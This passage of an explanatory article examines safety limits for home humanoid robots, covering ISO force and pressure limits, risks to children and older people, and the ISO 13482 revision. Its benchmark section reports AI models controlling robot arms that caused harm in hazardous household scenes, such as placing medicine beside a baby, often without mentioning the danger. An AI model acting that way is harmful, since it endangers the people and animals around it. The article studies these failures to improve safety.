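Keeping people at a distance, as Agility plans to do in warehouses, is also harder at home. Under the assumptions used for the warehouse, a humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s must detect an approaching person 2.5 m away to stop in time. Many kitchens are barely that wide, and the robot can't hand someone a cup without coming within reach. Some contact is likely, so a home robot depends more on force and pressure limits than a warehouse robot does.

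### Children, old people and people who are ill

ISO's contact limits come from tests on healthy adults. The review *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* warns that they may not be applied to children, elderly people or patients. A robot that helps someone out of a chair also has to push on them deliberately for several seconds, but the limits cover only accidental contact, and the review found that little is known about how much continuous force is acceptable on a patient.

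Researchers use child-sized crash dummies rather than run pain experiments on toddlers, which would be hard to justify. A toddler also couldn't reliably press a button when the pressure began to hurt. Someone must then decide what probability of injury is acceptable. According to Paez-Granados and Billard, playground safety uses the same cut-off as the car industry, a 5 per cent chance of serious head injury.

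This is much like ISO's method for robots, but it aims to prevent serious injury instead of pain, so the limits are far more lenient. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, accepting a 5 per cent risk of skull fracture would let a home robot hit a child at 1.41 m/s, while ISO's pain limit restricts a 15 kg cobot to 0.54 m/s where it could hit a factory worker's chest.

In the crash tests, the child dummy showed no significant risk of serious chest injury at 1.0 or 1.5 m/s. At 3.1 m/s, the chance of a serious neck injury was 20 per cent. The researchers caution that valid injury data for young children are scarce, and that a blow can damage organs in the chest without breaking a rib.

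For older people, the main concern is broken bones. Paez-Granados and Billard put the risk of a broken shin 1.68 times higher for men over 70 and 1.89 times higher for women over 70. If the 7.7 per cent chance from their slowest crash test applies to a younger man, a woman over 70 would have about a 15 per cent chance.

Research on car windows gives some idea of how much force breaks a trapped finger. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fingers from cadavers mostly broke under forces between 1,011 and 2,129 N, but in rare cases under as little as 291 N. The lowest figure is only about twice ISO's limit for slow pressing on a forefinger. A child's thinner finger would presumably break under less force.

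Adapting ISO's speed formula to a child by changing only the mass makes the limit less safe. If a small child's chest counts as 8 kg instead of an adult's 40 kg, the formula raises the permitted speed of a 15 kg robot from 0.54 to 0.78 m/s, because the lighter body moves away more easily. The robot would have to move more slowly around the child than around the adult only if the force limit also fell from 280 N to below about 195 N. The right force limit would have to come from data on children, which the pain studies don't contain.

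### Why validation needs a known task

Contact tests on an installed robot require a known tool, workpiece and path. The tool determines the contact area. The workpiece adds mass and may have sharp edges. The path determines which body part the robot might hit, how fast, and whether there is a wall or table behind that body part.

When someone asks a home robot to clear the table, its learned policy determines which objects it picks up, how it grips them and what path it takes. The maker can't test every combination in advance. If a home contains 300 objects, and each needs a test at three contact points against ten body parts, that makes 9,000 tests. The earlier study of four cobots took about 0.87 hours to test one contact point against one body part. At that rate, the tests would take about 7,800 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, and each new object would add 30 more tests.

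Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, similarly argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal conditions in a home. Designers of industrial robots, by contrast, can usually define the task, the workspace and the people in advance.

A maker can instead validate limits on speed, force and payload that apply to any task, but these limits only cover hazards that depend on how the robot moves.

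### A sponge, a knife and a pan of hot oil

Suppose a humanoid swings its hand from the sink to the stove at 0.5 m/s and hits an adult's chest. The arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, and carrying a pan of oil adds 2 kg. The table compares the peak force from the two-mass model with ISO's limits for an impact on the breastbone. The calculation assumes the sponge and the pan make broad contact and the knife hits point first, with a tip area of 1 mm².

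| Object | Peak force (N) | Allowed force (N) | Hazards the limits miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponge | 130 | 280 | Cleaning chemicals on the sponge |
| Kitchen knife | 130 | 2.4 | Slicing, or leaving the knife within a child's reach |
| Pan of hot oil | 170 | 280 | Burns, splashes and fire |

The sponge is harmless. The knife is well within the 280 N force limit, but the pressure limit of 240 N/cm² allows only 2.4 N on such a small tip. The hand would have to slow to 9 mm/s to meet the pressure limit, and would then take nearly a minute to move half a metre. This effectively bans the robot from carrying a knife point first near people. The controller can apply the ban only if the robot has identified the knife and which way it points.

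Pain limits also work poorly for blades. The standards base their thresholds on contact areas of at least 1 cm² and advise engineers to avoid edges and corners. In 468 tests, Kirschner and colleagues dropped pointed, wedge-shaped and sheet-like pieces of aluminium onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks. The pointed piece cut pig skin at an average of 496 N, with wide variation, and chicken skin at an average of 78 N. The skin on the back of a human hand is thicker than chicken skin, and processing at slaughter toughens pig skin, so the force that cuts human skin may lie between the two.

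The researchers conclude that a robot can avoid causing open wounds, even when it clamps a hand between an edged object and a hard surface, if it moves below about 0.5 m/s and has a low enough effective mass. They checked this with a real robot, which pressed a screwdriver into pig claws at 0.1 m/s. The screwdriver hit the bone in 16 of 19 attempts and never broke the skin. This is useful evidence for screwdrivers, but the drop tests used right-angled edges, not sharpened ones, and the tests left out slicing movements. The 0.5 m/s figure therefore shouldn't be used for a kitchen knife.

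The pan passes the force test, but its main danger is the oil. Neither the force formula nor the distance formula includes temperature, and ISO 13855 excludes ejected materials, so the correct separation distance may not protect a person from splashes.

A protective stop could itself cause the burn by spilling the oil. If the arm brakes at 3.3 m/s², as in the earlier example, the oil's surface tilts by up to about 19 degrees, ignoring sloshing. At the edge of a pan 24 cm wide, the oil rises by about 4 cm. Braking at 0.5 m/s² would keep the rise below 1 cm, but the arm would take one second to stop, and a person walks 1.6 m in that time.

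### Whether robot models recognise hazards

To handle the knife and the pan safely, the robot has to recognise what it is holding and who is nearby. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark they built partly from American hospital injury reports. Three leading models of the time averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy at identifying the likely injury from a written description. On video, two of them were 27 and 40 percentage points less accurate.

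The models also had trouble applying a robot's own limits. In one test, they received a rule, such as a maximum payload, and had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Even the best model broke the rule in 38.6 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and Google added a version of the benchmark for agents when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* (2026) points out that this kind of test doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

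Models are also better at recognising a hazard when asked about it than at responding safely when controlling a robot. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, control a simulated arm in 91 household scenes. In every scene, following the instruction would cause harm, so the only safe response was to refuse. The researchers also asked each model whether the same instructions were risky. The table shows results for six of the models.

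| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

For example, GPT-6 Astra said that closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path would be risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat but hit it with the door. In about half of all harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings reduced harm across all 12 models from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent, which is a worthwhile gain from one change to the prompt but far from a reliable safeguard.

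Poisoning was the hardest category, with harm in 61.1 per cent of runs. The tasks involved putting a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten. In one case, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". A robot could do this slowly, gently and at the correct distance, so no limit on force or separation would prevent it.

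Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language-action policies, which almost never refused by staying still. Their harm rates were mostly low because they could rarely do the tasks. Fine-tuning one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations raised its harm rate from 19.0 to 34.6 per cent. Improving only a policy's skill may therefore make it more dangerous.

These percentages are not accident rates, because every scene was hazardous and the simulator counted harm when objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. But if a home robot received 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 was hazardous, at Gemini 4 Argon's harm rate it would still create about four dangerous situations a year.

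Tests on real robots may leave out the worst performers. *LEASH* (2026), which tests household risks on a real arm, excluded GPT-6 Luna because the model had moved the arm unpredictably in early trials. This was the right decision for the operators' safety, but the physical results therefore cover only the more predictable models.

A second model could monitor the robot and intervene, but it would have to be fast as well as accurate. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests this approach on 438 household cases and finds serious limitations in current detectors. In ASIMOV-2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, in which time a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 38 cm.

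### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots in the home. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It applies to users "irrespective of age or capability", including the toddlers and elderly people whom the industrial standards leave out. But ISO acknowledges that in 2014 there were no exhaustive and internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts.

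The second edition, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will cover personal and professional service robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and it was still at that stage in June 2026.

ISO put an earlier draft to a vote between August and November 2024. That draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. Several of its clauses matter for humanoids:

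- instability while the robot travels, carries a load or collides with something
- collisions and intended physical contact
- the robot's autonomous decisions and actions
- how reliably its safety functions must work

The draft's definitions leave much to the manufacturer's judgment. The draft defines a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk and an "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits, without giving a number for either.

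The draft lists the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 as a normative reference, but according to a footnote, users should consider whether its numbers suit elderly people and children. ISO/TS 15066 is not a normative reference, so its adult pain limits don't apply automatically. That is reasonable given who took part in the studies, but the list includes no equivalent limits for other people.

### Should the standard set limits?

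IEEE Spectrum reports that the revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no enforcement mechanisms. Lee's criticism is narrower. He says the standard recognises hazards that arise because people and robots react to each other, but has no binding criteria or tests for them. For example, a person and a robot may both step the same way to avoid a collision.

The narrower criticism is easier to defend. The 2024 draft has a section on verification and validation for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, so makers have to check their designs. But its annexes give example evaluation methods only for boarding lifts and braking distance, and neither is mandatory. The point about enforcement is weaker, because governments, not ISO, enforce safety law.

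Lee also asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says the working groups don't systematically include them. ISO made a similar choice of baseline when it picked the 75th percentile for the cobot limits.

The best argument for leaving limits to each maker's risk assessment is that service robots differ so much. According to the draft's introduction, the same hazard can carry different risks in different robots. A limit strict enough for a heavy humanoid could needlessly restrict a small tabletop robot, and one meant for accidental bumps could stop a care robot from supporting someone's weight. Setting a limit for children without data could also create false confidence.

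The company that decides which contacts to allow also wants to sell the robot, and buyers can't compare private risk assessments. Warnings don't solve this either, because a toddler can't read the clear labels and detailed manual that BSI's consumer guide to personal care robots calls for.

ISO could require makers to publish the measured force and pressure for each part of the robot, its stopping distances and the ages of the people they designed it for. Others could then check the makers' judgment, even without an agreed pain limit for children.

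### Possible answers

Setting limits for literally the most vulnerable person would make the robot almost useless. In Fraunhofer's tests on adults, the most sensitive reading on the abdomen was about 5 N. With the stiffness that DGUV specifies for the abdomen, a 3 kg arm would have to move slower than about 3 cm/s to stay under that force. A committee would still have to choose a percentile, this time for a population that includes children and frail people. Lower limits are worth having, but someone has to collect the data needed to set them.

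A maker could instead approve only certain tasks and objects, which would make validation possible again. It could exclude knives, hot liquids and medicine. Lee objects that a robot restricted to controlled conditions isn't a domestic humanoid. That is more a commercial problem than a safety problem, and a robot that only folds laundry and carries dishes could still be useful.

Enforcing the list is harder. In 34 of the 91 scenes that Chang and colleagues tested, the instruction was an ordinary request and only the image showed the danger. An approved list could easily include closing a microwave, which would be dangerous with a cat in the way. Physical restrictions are more reliable where they apply. A robot that can't lift more than 1 kg can't pick up the 2 kg pan, even if it mistakes the oil for water. But it could still lift a kitchen knife, so the owner would have to lock the knife away.

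Making a robot slow and light, like 1X's NEO, reduces the force of a blow and gives people more time to move. This is the best of the four answers for ordinary bumps, and it works even if the robot fails to recognise a child. It helps much less with falls, and it doesn't prevent harm from medicine left beside a baby.

Makers could also rely on evidence from robots already in homes. Suppose 10,000 robots each work near people for four hours a day. Seventy-five days without a serious injury would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such injuries happen less than once in a million hours. But if only one home in ten has a small child, who is near the robot for an hour a day, collecting the same evidence for small children would take more than eight years. The robot's software would change many times in that time, and the first families would bear the risk while the makers collected the data.

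Field data are still essential for finding hazards that nobody predicted. ASIMOV-2.0 draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and such reports could also reveal accidents with robots. To calculate an accident rate, researchers would also need manufacturers to report how many hours their robots spend near people of different ages.

The safest first home robot would probably have light arms, a base that stays upright without power, a low payload limit, and a short list of tasks that involve nothing sharp, hot or poisonous. The maker could start in homes without small children, though many of the remaining customers would be older people, who are more likely to break a bone if the robot knocks them over.
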